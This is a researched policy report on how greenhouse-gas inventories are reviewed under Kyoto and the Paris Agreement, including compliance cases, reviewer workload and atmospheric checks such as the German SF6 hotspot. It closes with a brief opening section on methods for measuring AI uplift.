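Gillenwater, who led the development of the online courses for inventory reviewers, concluded that Kyoto had no real enforcement mechanism and that its compliance system had yet to be tested. That is too sweeping, because by February 2010 the branch had already suspended and readmitted Greece and ruled against Croatia. His criticism fits the emissions targets much better than the reporting rules. Greece wanted to remain in the system and could solve its problem with a contract, a few staff and a better archive. Meeting the target would have cost Canada far more, and it could legally leave. Penalties in an agreement on AI could fail in the same way if compliance is expensive and countries are free to leave.

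Canada's two encounters with the Committee show how much the cost of compliance mattered. In 2008 Canada finished its registry within two months of the critical review report and sent a delegation to Bonn to defend its record. In 2011, when the issue was its emissions rather than its registry, it left the Protocol before the branch could open a case.

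## Review without sanctions under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement kept expert review but dropped the penalties. Review teams can no longer replace a country's figure with their own, and no committee can suspend a country the way Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended Greece. Review now also covers countries such as China and Ghana, which had no emissions limit under Kyoto.

Article 13 of the agreement requires the reports and the reviews. Decision 18/CMA.1, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines*, sets out the detailed rules. Governments adopted it in 2018 and must review it by 2028.

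### What reviewers examine and what they must leave alone

The technical expert review covers a country's inventory and its progress towards its nationally determined contribution, the climate plan in which it sets its own target. For developed countries, it also covers the money, technology and training they have provided to developing countries. A country can also ask for a review of its chapter on adapting to climate change, and at least seven had done so by the end of 2025.

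Reviewers check whether the report follows the rules. Under decision 18/CMA.1, they may not:

- make political judgements
- review whether a country's target, or the indicators it has chosen to track it, are adequate or appropriate
- review whether its domestic policies or its support for other countries are adequate
- question a developing country's decision to use the relaxed rules open to it, or ask whether it could have managed without them.

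Suppose a country promises to keep its 2030 emissions below 150 million tonnes, but its own projections show that existing policies will hold them to 130 million, so the target requires nothing new. A review team can check that the country has explained its projection and that its indicator matches its target, and it can report that the country is on course. It can't write that the target is too weak, although readers can infer this from the report.

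Conditional targets restrict the reviewers further. Some countries promise a larger cut if they receive money or technology from abroad, but many don't describe the conditions. UNFCCC's draft *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) gives the lead reviewers' guidance on such targets from May 2026. The review team should ask what the conditions are, but the country decides whether they have been met. If the country says they have not been fully met, the team should not assess progress towards the conditional target unless the country wants it to. A government can therefore avoid being assessed against a conditional target by saying that it did not receive the support.

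### Flexibility for developing countries

Flexibility, the use of relaxed rules, applies only to particular requirements, and the decision sets a limit on most of them.

| Requirement | Standard rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Share of emissions that the key categories must cover | 95% | At least 85% |
| Size below which a country may leave out a source | 0.05% of national emissions, and no more than 500,000 tonnes | 0.1%, and no more than 1 million tonnes |
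| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus certain others the country already counts |
| Years | Every year since 1990 | The reference year of the target, and every year from 2020 |
| Time to answer reviewers' questions | Two weeks | Three weeks |
| Time to comment on the draft review | One month | Three months |

A country that uses one of the relaxed reporting rules must say which one, describe briefly what it lacks and estimate when it will be able to do better. Reviewers can check that it has done these three things but must accept the answers. The lead reviewers concluded that a country that takes extra time during the review doesn't need to justify it.

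Of the 66 developing countries whose first reports the secretariat summarised in 2025, 47 used at least one flexibility provision, mainly for the coverage of their inventories and for emissions projections, according to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*.

The ban on questioning a country's need for flexibility protects poor countries from having to argue with foreign experts about their own competence. It also protects countries whose need is less obvious. A first report usually involves a visit by reviewers, but developing countries that need flexibility can choose a centralised review instead. China's first report was reviewed this way in September 2025, as a photograph in UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025) shows. Reviewers may not ask whether China, the world's largest emitter, lacks the capacity to host half a dozen experts for a week.

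### Recommendations and encouragements

Reviewers write up each problem as an "area of improvement". They attach a recommendation if the rule says that a country "shall" do something, but can attach only an encouragement if the rule says "should".

| What is missing | What the rule says | What the team writes |
|---|---|---|
| The standard emissions tables | "Shall" | A recommendation |
| A table of the country's climate policies | "Shall, to the extent possible" | A recommendation to provide it "to the extent possible" |
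| Estimates of how much each policy cuts emissions | "Shall, to the extent possible", with flexibility available | The same recommendation, or an encouragement if the country uses flexibility |
| Lasting arrangements for compiling the inventory | "Should" | An encouragement |

Greece lost its trading rights over problems with its inventory arrangements, the subject of the last row. If a review team found the same problems today, it could recommend that Greece describe its arrangements properly, because describing them is mandatory. It could only encourage Greece to maintain them.

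Countries don't have to follow either kind of advice, but the distinction has some practical effect because the compliance committee can take up repeated failures only on the basis of recommendations.

### The reports on Australia and Ghana

Experts visited Canberra from 8 to 12 September 2025 to review Australia's report, and UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) came out seven months later, on 14 April 2026. The findings are in a separate addendum, UNFCCC's *Areas of improvement identified during the technical expert review*, which consists of 20 tables. Each table has one column for the requirement and another for the problem and the resulting recommendation or encouragement. The table on general reporting rules has a single entry, "No areas of improvement identified".

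The addendum contains no overall grade and no finding that Australia is compliant or non-compliant. Unless otherwise stated, its advice is for the next transparency report or the next inventory. Australia submitted its next inventory on 14 April 2026, the day the review was published. The inventory's compilers would have known the review's main points since September, but people outside the government could not start comparing the new inventory with the reviewers' advice until that day.

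A team reviewed Ghana's report in Bonn from 8 to 12 December 2025, without visiting Ghana. The abstract of UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* of Ghana lists the training and other capacity that Ghana needs, as identified by Ghana and by the team in consultation with it. The Australian summary has no such list. For a developing country, the review is therefore also a needs assessment that the government can show to donors. That gives officials a reason to tell reviewers about a weakness they might otherwise hide.

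People who prepare these reports generally value the reviews but find them tiring. PATPA's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a set of training slides from a partnership of governments working on climate reporting, warns that answering reviewers' questions takes a lot of time and that reviews turn up many small inconsistencies. Some recommendations are impossible to carry out because the country has no data or no money, but the slides advise putting them in the national improvement plan anyway. *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), from Germany's development agency GIZ, reports that some participants at a 2025 workshop in Bangkok, attended by people from 37 countries, wanted the secretariat to tell reviewers what is "good enough".

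### Questions from other governments

A public stage, the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", follows the expert review. Other governments send written questions, and the country then presents its report at a UN climate meeting and answers questions in front of them. These governments may ask about matters the experts did not address, although they too are supposed to be facilitative.

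Thirty-seven countries presented their transparency reports in Bonn in June 2026, the largest session so far. UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) counts 148 written questions from 25 Parties, an average of four per presenting country. About half concerned climate policies and targets, and a fifth concerned the institutions behind the reports. Delegates also held 14 rounds of informal conversations lasting five minutes each.

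Four questions is little scrutiny for a country like China, which presented at that session. In an October 2026 brief, *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability judged that the main shortfall of the first round was how little attention this stage drew from governments and civil society. Yet participants in the Bangkok workshop had complained about the number of questions in both the expert review and the public stage. Some proposed a cap on written questions, and some wanted questioners to take a "positive vibes" approach because the purpose was sharing rather than reviewing.

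Both sides have a point. Answering four questions can be a burden for an office of three people. But most governments asked no questions, and the procedure relies on governments to press one another because the experts are not allowed to.

### The committee that can write letters

Article 15 set up the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee. UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* describes the committee as expert-based, facilitative and non-adversarial, and the committee cannot impose penalties.

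The committee opens a case on its own initiative when a country has not submitted a climate plan or a mandatory report, or has not taken part in the public questioning. It can write to the government, hold consultations, help the country approach sources of funding, recommend an action plan and issue a finding of fact. It does not assess the content of climate plans or reports. If a country submits reports that repeatedly break the rules, the committee can discuss these "significant and persistent inconsistencies" only if the country consents. In May 2026 the lead reviewers and the committee were still working out how to define that phrase.

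UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that the committee opened 208 cases in 2025. Most countries had missed the deadline for a new climate plan, and many had not submitted a transparency report. One country can account for several cases, and the agreement has only 194 Parties, so C2ES's figure of 208 Parties failing to meet their obligations is too high. Roughly 59 cases were still pending by August 2026. That is the sum of the 45 countries without a new climate plan and the 14 that were missing a mandatory report or other required information in July.

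Between October 2025 and March 2026, 13 countries submitted overdue mandatory reports, but only one more caught up by July. Over those nine months, the number of countries behind on reporting fell by about half. The committee's letters probably helped, but some of those countries would have eventually submitted their reports without them. Participants in the Bangkok workshop blamed delays on missing data, staff shortages and late funding, which letters do not solve.

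Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that twelve governments had ignored the committee's repeated attempts to find out why they had no new climate plan. The committee responded by inviting them to its next meeting. These cases concerned plans, not transparency reports, but the committee can take the same measures for both. Greece, by comparison, sent a deputy minister to Bonn within ten weeks of its review report.

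### The first cycle in numbers

The first transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024. The latest counts come from the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the climate conference in Antalya that also invited countries to submit their next reports on time. Governments did not adopt the draft, which covered many other subjects. In the statement *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), UN climate chief Stiell says the draft did not gain consensus.

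| Measure | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the agreement | 194 | July 2026 |
| First reports submitted | 140 | 17 November 2026 |
| Expert reviews completed | 112 | 17 November 2026 |
| Parties that had taken part in public questioning | 80 | 17 November 2026 |
| Parties with mandatory reports or information missing | 14 | July 2026 |

Fifty-four Parties had therefore submitted no first report nearly two years after the deadline, but most of them had broken no rule, because the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. In July, 105 Parties had met all their mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not, which leaves about 75 with this discretion. Reporting under the agreement is close to universal among the countries that must report, but at most about 35 of the 75 with discretion can be among the 140 Parties that reported.

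Reviews started slowly, with only three in 2024. The secretariat had completed 50 by the end of 2025 with over 300 experts, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026). Another 62 followed in the first ten and a half months of 2026, so 28 of the submitted reports were still awaiting review in mid-November, six weeks before the second round was due.

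That round has a deadline of 31 December 2026. On 20 May, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* listed inventories from 38 Parties, nearly all of them developed countries, but no complete reports. Greece submitted fourth, nine days before the usual April date. The second reports will give the first real evidence of whether countries act on recommendations that nobody can enforce. Countries still waiting for their first review will have to write their second reports without recommendations.

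### The 2019 forecast of experts and staff

In *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, four specialists in emissions reporting considered what would happen if every Party submitted its first report in 2024 (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019). They estimated that the reviews would need about three times as many experts as the various climate reviews had used in 2017 and 2018. The secretariat, which had about 25 review officers to organise reviews and support the teams, would need about 98. They concluded that enlarging the existing process would be unsustainable in people, money and time.

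The expected rush did not happen, because many countries reported late or not at all and the secretariat spread the reviews over two years. The forecast is hard to score because it depended on a condition that was not met.

The recent pace of 62 reviews in ten and a half months is about 71 a year, or 142 in a two-year cycle, just enough to cover the 140 countries that have reported. Covering all 194 would take 97 a year, over a third more. At this pace, the secretariat can keep up with the present level of participation, but it would fall behind again if the missing countries reported as they are being asked to.

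The supply of trained reviewers looks better than Hanle and colleagues feared. Some 1,700 experts were certified for the new reviews by June 2025, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025). But many may be too busy to serve, as many were for the older reviews. Hanle and colleagues proposed paying reviewers, at a cost of about $4 million a year, partly so that the secretariat could hold them to deadlines.

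The secretariat has also looked for ways to make reviews more efficient. In May 2026 it held the first centralised review for a group of least developed countries, in Kigali, and the lead reviewers asked it to repeat the format. The secretariat also keeps a database of difficult points so that review teams don't have to settle them again. At the lead reviewers' 2026 meeting, 87 experts agreed on guidance for eight such points, according to UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews*.

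### Who pays, and what happens when a large country leaves

Decision 18/CMA.1 asks the secretariat to carry out its tasks "subject to the availability of financial resources". The secretariat relies on voluntary contributions on top of its regular budget. These contributions helped pay for the 2024 and 2025 reviews, and donors have said they intend to continue contributing in 2026 and 2027. The lead reviewers nevertheless said the plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depend on this money arriving.

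Funding has fallen short before. In 2022, the secretariat could afford to review only 38 of the inventories that developed countries submitted, according to a UNFCCC presentation. In 2025, the expert group that helps developing countries with their reports had to cancel its regular regional training workshops for lack of funds and ran smaller ones with partners instead, according to UNFCCC's *Regional hands-on training workshops of the Consultative Group of Experts*. Such cuts will probably lead to weaker reports later, which take reviewers longer to check.

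C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) lists tighter budgets and the withdrawal of the United States among the pressures on the climate negotiations. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and is not on the UNFCCC's list of countries that must submit a second transparency report. As long as it belongs to the 1992 Convention, it must still submit an annual inventory, and the older review rules would apply to it. But the Paris compliance committee can't open a case about a country outside the agreement. The world's second-largest emitter now has no duty under Paris to explain its progress, and other governments have lost the opportunity to question it about that progress.

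### Whether review works better without penalties

Supporters of the Paris design think countries speak more freely when they don't risk punishment. C2ES's *Capitalizing On Transparency to Accelerate Climate Action* argues that a non-intrusive, non-punitive process is a good way to start productive conversations among governments. The Maryland brief calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive.

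The best evidence for this view is the number of countries taking part. Kyoto's first round of limits bound 37 countries and the European Union, whereas 140 Parties have now submitted reports under common rules. Many developing countries published a comprehensive inventory document for the first time. Most of them would probably not have joined a system that could suspend them for a staffing gap, though the relaxed rules and the help with funding must also have attracted them.

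The evidence for greater candour is thinner. Forty-seven developing countries publicly declared that they lacked the capacity to meet some requirement. When Greece told reviewers in 2007 that its inventory system was in transition, the admission became part of the case against it. But under the Paris Agreement, a country that declares a weakness gets an easier rule, so a declaration isn't proof of honesty. Nobody has shown that reviewers' inability to punish errors makes the inventories more accurate.

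Critics doubt that reporting can do what governments expect of it. In *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?*, Van Deursen and Gupta examine the assumption that mandatory reporting and review can make up for voluntary targets. Climate Strategies' *Transparency Adherence Indices* raises the possibility that, contrary to the usual view, countries report well because they are already ambitious, and reporting does little to make them so. If that is right, reviewers will get the fullest reports from the governments that least need pressure. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the first Paris cycle can't settle it, because ambitious countries also tend to have larger inventory offices.

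Removing sanctions seems to have done little harm among countries that want to take part. Most of them answer the questions, and their complaints are about workload. The lack of sanctions matters for the 14 countries that had not met their reporting duties, for a government that submits the same flawed report every two years, and for one that does not answer correspondence. The Kyoto Protocol had a remedy for at least the first two cases, but only for countries that stayed in it. Canada left Kyoto when compliance became expensive, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement even though the agreement could not have punished it.

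## What inventory review costs, what it catches and what it misses

Reviewing one country's inventory takes about 80 to 150 working days, and the country's reported total usually changes little afterwards. Tinus Pulles, an emissions specialist and lead reviewer, made both points in 2016 in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* and compared review to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut. His study gives a useful estimate of how much work review takes, but it is less informative about what review achieves, because a reported total can stay the same and still be wrong.

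### How much work a review takes

Early in 2016 Pulles emailed a short questionnaire to about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff, asking how many days they spent on each part of a review. Forty-six replied within two weeks. About 70 per cent of them were from Annex I countries, and six had served as review officers at the secretariat.

| Work on one country | In-country review | Centralised review |
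|---|---|---|
| Preparation by each expert | 6–7 days | 2 days, and 2 more for a lead reviewer |
| Preparation by the review officer | 12 days | Almost 5 days |
| Review week | 6 days each | 6 days each, shared among three to five countries |
| Total for everyone, including the report | About 150 days | 83 days |

The visit accounts for 42 of the 150 days (six experts and a review officer for six days each). The rest of the work, more than two-thirds, takes place at desks before and after the visit. Secretariat staff spend about twice as long finishing a report as preparing for the review.

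About a fifth of the reviews between 2009 and 2014 were in-country, so the cost of reviewing 42 countries in a year comes to:

42 × (0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 83) = about 4,050 working days

Pulles rounds this to 4,000 working days and attributes a quarter of them to the secretariat. At 220 working days a year, the total equals about 18 people working full time. It leaves out the time that governments spend answering questions. It is also rough, because it relies on people's recollections and fewer than a quarter of those invited replied.

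Eighteen people was a small number to check the industrialised world's emissions accounts when governments were trading emissions units based on them. Reviews are probably limited by a shortage of qualified reviewers rather than of money, and Pulles expected the Paris Agreement to double the workload even if reviews took place only every two years.

### How far the totals moved

Pulles then looked at what this work changed by comparing five estimates of each country's 2008 emissions. Countries resubmit their whole series every year, so 2008 appears in every inventory from 2010 to 2014. He used the figures as countries first submitted them each year, so a correction made during one review shows up in the next year's submission.

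Outside land use, most changes in a sector's estimate from one submission to the next were between 0.03 and 3 per cent, and increases were about as common as decreases. At most 30 to 40 per cent of the national totals varied by more than a few per cent, and the larger variations tended to be in countries with small emissions. The new estimates were almost always within the uncertainty range of the old ones.

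For land use, however, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported net emissions for 2008 in some submissions and net removals in others. Review teams accepted these reversals year after year. Pulles suspected that the IPCC's guidance for the sector was either incomplete or open to too many interpretations, and he wondered whether reviewing land use made any technical sense until the guidance was fixed.

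For the other sectors, he concluded that the changes were "technically irrelevant" because nobody could prove that the later figures were closer to the truth. He proposed that reviewers ignore any issue that would change the national total by less than a half or a third of the total's uncertainty. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes, give or take 5 per cent, the threshold would be 2.5 million or 1.7 million tonnes. By comparison, the limit for leaving out a small source in such a country is 50,000 tonnes.

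On size alone, this threshold could have let through all six Greek estimates that reviewers replaced in 2007. The largest cut, for nitrous oxide, was 1.8 per cent of Greece's base-year emissions. But Pulles would apply the threshold only if the country's national system was sound, the automated checks showed nothing serious, and the implied emission factors fell within the uncertainty range of the IPCC's defaults. Greece's main factor for nitrous oxide was 11 times the default, so reviewers would still have examined it.

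In *A fit-for-purpose approach for reporting and review under UNFCCC's Enhanced Transparency Framework*, Pulles and Hanle (2023) later called the existing workload "possibly unsustainable". As another way to reduce it, they proposed that each team assume the previous team did its job and look only at what has changed. This would suit a mature inventory, but an error that the first team missed could then remain in the inventory indefinitely.

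### Why the totals might be stable

Part of Pulles's reasoning is hard to fault. He treated the recalculations as largely improvements made in response to reviews, including countries' own internal ones, although countries also recalculate when their statistics improve. This assumption should overstate the effect of the UNFCCC reviews, but he still found only a small effect on the totals.

The claim that an error within the uncertainty range is irrelevant is weaker. If compilers in the hypothetical country with farmed peat used the factor for a cool climate, their estimate would be half what it should be but still well inside its uncertainty range of 91 per cent. A reviewer who caught the mistake would still improve the estimate, because using the wrong row of a table adds a separate error to the uncertainty about peat that the range covers.

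The study's timing also matters. The strict reviews that fixed the Kyoto allowances took place in 2007 and 2008, after several years of annual reviews, and the first of Pulles's five estimates dates from 2010. By then reviewers had already dealt with cases like Greece's, so a study of the following years would tend to find little left to correct. Pulles sensibly avoided the earliest data because the review process was still developing, but reviewers had the most to correct in those early years.

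Deterrence is harder to test because its benefits do not appear as corrections. A compiler who expects a reviewer to ask for the file behind a number, for example, has a reason to keep that file. Pulles acknowledged that review might deter cheating and increase confidence, but he had no way to measure either. The corrections to 2008 emissions in his data were not mostly upwards, which suggests that either there was little deliberate understatement or review did not detect it.

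No comparable group of rich countries went without review, so the data can't separate these explanations. The most likely explanation is that most of these inventories were already fairly good by 2010, partly because of earlier reviews, and that another full review each year did little to make the totals excluding land use more accurate.

### What the US auditors found in 2010

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, studied the same system from outside in *Climate Change* (2010). Its staff read the latest reviews of seven large Annex I emitters, examined the inventories of seven large developing countries and interviewed 15 experts.

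The seven Annex I inventories were generally comparable and of high quality, and they had improved since GAO last looked in 2003. Germany and Japan, which had then submitted tables without the document explaining them, now supplied it routinely. Russia had produced its first full uncertainty analysis. Four of the experts said inventories had improved in many countries because their quality was tied to access to Kyoto's carbon market.

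GAO also gives examples of reviewers finding real problems:

- Germany had changed its methods for agriculture without justifying the change, which lowered its reported emissions for 2006 by about 1.2 per cent of the national total. It went back to the old methods in its next inventory.
- The United States was using data on the carbon content of coal collected between 1973 and 1989. Its next inventory had newer data.
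- Australia revised its estimate for cropland after reviewers pointed out that it had to reflect changes in how farmers managed the land. The revision lowered the 1990 figure by 138 per cent and turned a source into a sink.

The German and American corrections appeared within a year, and neither required a sanction. Australia's correction shows that a review can greatly change the figure for the land-use sector.

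GAO's favourable verdict is less independent than it looks. GAO staff relied on the review reports and on experts, some of whom had served on review teams, and did not assess the Annex I inventories themselves. The reviewers judged quality mainly by whether a country had followed the guidelines. Russia's inventory therefore counted as high quality even though Russia put its uncertainty at about 40 per cent, or 800 million tonnes, slightly more than Canada's total emissions.

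Six experts told GAO that the lack of independent verification was a limitation. Even the international statistics that review teams compare with a country's fuel figures usually come from that country's government. This may have mattered a great deal in one case GAO describes. In 2009 the national audit office of an Annex I country, which GAO does not name, concluded that the country's inventory might understate emissions by about a third because the compilers had used questionable statistics. The responsible agencies generally agreed with the audit office's recommendations. The international review of that inventory had not identified the problem.

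A domestic auditor could probably question the agencies that supplied the statistics, whereas an international team usually takes the statistics as given. GAO also pointed out that no independent body had ever assessed the review process, although UN oversight bodies had the power to.

### Reporting by developing countries

In 2010 developing countries' inventories received no formal review, and GAO found them much weaker than those of developed countries. The latest inventories from Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Malaysia stopped at 1994. Of the seven developing countries in GAO's sample, only Mexico had identified its key categories.

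These countries are a poor comparison group for measuring the effect of review, because they also had looser rules, less money and no emissions limits. Eleven of GAO's experts said these countries had little incentive to do better. Some governments may have avoided extra reporting because they saw it as a first step towards a binding limit.

Later evidence is mixed. Umemiya and White (2024), in *National GHG inventory capacity in developing countries*, scored 369 inventories from 133 countries on capacity and quality. Roughly half the countries improved between 1997 and 2019. The most persistent problems were with promptness, accuracy and consistency. Carbon Brief's *Half of developing countries still struggle to report greenhouse gas emissions* reports that 64 of the 133 countries had high or significantly improved capacity.

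These countries had no formal reviews until after 2010, so any progress in the first 13 years of that period must have come from something else, such as practice, training or foreign funding. Reporting can therefore improve without review, though in half of these countries it did not.

Better reporting also doesn't guarantee a reliable figure. Climate Policy Lab (2023), in a submission to the UN climate talks, cites a study which found that Malaysia's third biennial update report overestimated the net effect of the country's forests by as much as four times. Malaysia already had experience with reporting by then.

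### How to check an inventory against the air

A gas that escapes from a factory ends up in the atmosphere whether or not anyone reports it. AI uplift lacks this kind of outside evidence. Scientists estimate emissions from the atmospheric evidence using a calculation called an inversion. They measure the concentration of the gas at several stations and use weather data to work out where the air came from. They start with a first guess at emissions, called the prior, and adjust it until the concentrations it predicts match the measured ones as closely as possible.

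*Emerging reporting and verification needs under the Paris Agreement* (Perugini, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) explains why inversion, which estimates emissions from measurements of gases in the air, can't simply replace inventories. Air crosses borders, so emissions from neighbouring countries are hard to separate. An inversion usually can't distinguish the detailed categories an inventory must report, and over land it can't separate human-caused CO2 from the CO2 that forests and soils exchange naturally. It works best for methane and for fluorinated gases, which are synthetic gases used in refrigeration and electrical equipment.

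This limitation matters less because inventories already estimate CO2 from fuel well. In the European figures that Perugini and colleagues cite, the uncertainty is 1.1 per cent for energy, 47 per cent for agriculture and 51.5 per cent for waste. Methane makes up a large part of agriculture and waste emissions, so atmospheric measurements can help where inventories are weakest. Land use, with an uncertainty of 34.3 per cent, remains difficult for both inventories and atmospheric measurements.

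### The sulphur hexafluoride in southern Germany

Sulphur hexafluoride, or SF6, insulates electrical switchgear, and a kilogram of it warms the climate about as much as 24 tonnes of CO2. German manufacturers also once filled soundproof windows with it. Nobody labelled these windows, so the inventory compilers could not count them as they were scrapped and instead used a model that assumed each window lasted 25 years and then released its gas. By this estimate, old windows accounted for 82 per cent of Germany's SF6 emissions in 2020 and 68 per cent in 2022.

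If that were right, SF6 emissions should come from all over the country, with somewhat more around the big cities. Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues tested this in *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, using measurements from 22 European stations between 2020 and 2023. Their prior spread Germany's emissions evenly across the country, so any hotspot in the result had to come from the measurements.

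The researchers found a hotspot around Heilbronn, in south-west Germany, that accounted for an average of 37 per cent of the national total. Its emissions fell from 59 tonnes in 2020 to 29 tonnes in 2023, with an uncertainty of 11 to 16 tonnes each year. When the researchers removed all the German stations, the hotspot remained but was less sharply located. A second model with different weather data also found it but estimated only about half as much gas in a similar area, so the location is much more certain than the amount.

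The national total, however, was about right. For 2020 the inventory gave 132 tonnes, and the two inversions gave 112 ± 26 and 119 ± 20. Meixner and colleagues concluded that the inventory had probably overestimated emissions from the windows and underestimated those from industry, and that the two errors roughly cancelled. Comparing totals would not have revealed either error. The mistake still matters for policy, because a leak at a factory can be fixed, but a government that blames the windows can do little except wait for the last of them to be scrapped.

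Europe's only factory that makes and recycles SF6 lies inside the hotspot. The factory, in the town of Bad Wimpfen, belongs to the chemicals company Solvay, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*. Solvay reported emissions of 56 kilograms for 2023, according to Particle.news' *German Regulators Target Suspected SF6 Hotspot Near Heilbronn*. That is less than a five-hundredth of what the researchers estimated for the area. The state environment ministry says the study can't conclusively attribute the gas to a single plant, but officials found previously unknown releases at the site during checks. Solvay hasn't confirmed a leak but says it is monitoring the situation and taking measures.

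Thirty tonnes of SF6 is equivalent to about 0.7 million tonnes of CO2. Germany emits around 650 million tonnes a year, according to osna.fm's *German Companies Cut Sulfur Hexafluoride Usage by 19 Percent*, so the hotspot is about 0.1 per cent of the total. That is more than twice the size of the largest source a developed country may leave out of its inventory, but far below Pulles's threshold. Germany put its overall uncertainty at 10 per cent in 2009, so reviewers using his threshold could have ignored anything below 20 million tonnes.

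Earlier atmospheric studies had pointed to a large source in southern Germany, and a report by the European Commission's research centre had noted a growing gap between reported and measured SF6 in 2018. Germany's inventory still did not include the source in December 2025, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2* (2025). The German Environment Agency, which had commissioned the research, accepts in *Persistent fluorinated greenhouse gases* that the inventory attributed emissions to the wrong sources and places. It defends the national total as plausible and promises to deal with the discrepancies in the submission due in early 2026.

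### Methane from space

Satellites can measure methane in countries that have few ground stations. *High-resolution estimates of national methane emissions for all countries of the world* (East, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) presented early results from a single calculation for every country. The full study, published in Nature Communications that December, combines 2023 data from two satellite systems and covers 161 countries in cells as small as 25 kilometres across.

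AllMind's *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations*, a news summary of the study, puts methane emissions from human activity in 2023 at 375 million tonnes, about 15 per cent more than countries had reported to the UNFCCC. The gap was 32 per cent for oil and gas. In a quarter of the countries, emissions were more than 50 per cent higher than reported.

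A gap of 15 per cent is about 49 million tonnes of methane, which is roughly twice Germany's total greenhouse gas emissions at the usual conversion of 28 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of methane. Some of the gap is probably due to outdated reports rather than inaccurate ones, since many developing countries' latest figures were years old.

The study used the countries' own reports as its prior. This makes the gaps more convincing, because the satellite data had to pull the estimates away from the reported figures. Agreement is weaker evidence, because where the satellites collected little useful data, for example because of cloud, the estimate stays close to whatever the government reported.

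Other estimates of methane emissions are also higher than the official inventories, but by different amounts. An early assessment from the satellite MethaneSAT covered 45 regions with half of the world's onshore oil and gas production and found emissions far above the inventories, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. The International Energy Agency puts methane from the whole energy sector about 80 per cent above what countries report, according to Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. This figure is not directly comparable with the 32 per cent for oil and gas, but the outside estimates clearly have large uncertainties of their own.

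Meixner and colleagues note that checking an inventory against the atmosphere is not legally binding, so a government does not have to respond to such a gap. The result is also of little use to compilers unless it identifies a source or a factor they can change. Perugini and colleagues suggest dividing the emissions from an inversion by the activity data to get an emission factor that compilers can compare with their own. One such study produced a higher emission factor for methane from Chinese coal mines than the inventories used.

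A few governments do atmospheric checks on their own inventories. Perugini and colleagues listed the UK, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand in 2021 as countries that had used inversions to verify their inventories. Germany's agency now says such analyses contribute to quality assurance in climate reporting. Inventory compilers in these countries can investigate a mismatch themselves, using company data that an international team might never see.

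### Errors that review catches and errors it passes

The cases sort fairly well by whether the evidence of the error is in the documents.

| Kind of error | Example | What a review can do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of a known source | Slovakia reported industrial gases as not occurring, although its neighbours had them | Catch it by comparing countries and going through the list of categories |
| Arithmetic | Greece rounded the carbon content of its lignite | Catch it by redoing the calculation |
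| Undocumented choice | Germany changed its agricultural methods without a justification | Catch it because the explanation is missing |
| Broken institution | Greece could not show who would compile its next inventory | Catch it by asking to meet the staff and see the archive |
| Wrong agreed factor | The IPCC default for methane from sheep is half of Denmark's own figure | Usually pass it, because the country followed the manual |
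| Unknown source | The inventory's window model could not account for the SF6 hotspot near Heilbronn | Pass it, because nothing in the tables points to it |
| False underlying data | An audit office found questionable statistics that may have hidden a third of a country's emissions | Often pass it, because the calculation from the data is correct |

A wrong emission factor is the most awkward of these for reviewers, because the rules they enforce can cause the error. A country with sheep like Denmark's and no research of its own would follow the manual, use the default factor and report half of the sheep's true emissions. The same error can affect many countries at once. Perugini and colleagues cite an inversion that found a higher worldwide factor for nitrous oxide from agriculture than the IPCC's default. Only new research can correct such a factor, and the IPCC and governments then have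 to adopt the result.

Reviewers can sometimes detect false data. In Athens, they could challenge Greece's figures for aviation fuel and firewood because they had a second set of records for comparison. This method fails when both sets come from the same office, or when only one company has the data. Meixner and colleagues point out that inventories for fluorinated gases rely on data that industry submits voluntarily. If a plant wrongly reports 56 kilograms, and the compilers copy the number correctly and document its source, a reviewer who traces it back to the plant's report will find the same number.

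## How AI uplift is measured and reported

Emissions compilers can start from national statistics, but nobody keeps similar statistics on how many people could do a harmful task with and without AI. A government that wants to publish an uplift finding therefore has to run tests or use researchers' results, and test design can greatly change the result.

### The available kinds of evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, lists the institute's methods, including the first three in this table. Incident data come mostly from security investigators and from companies that notice misuse of their own systems.

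| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The difference in success between people with AI and similar people without it | People unlike the participants, and models released after the trial |
| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get a system to do when they deliberately try to misuse it | Whether a beginner could do the same, and what the specialists could do without AI |
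| Automated tests | How well a model performs on a fixed set of tasks, usually graded by software | The human user |
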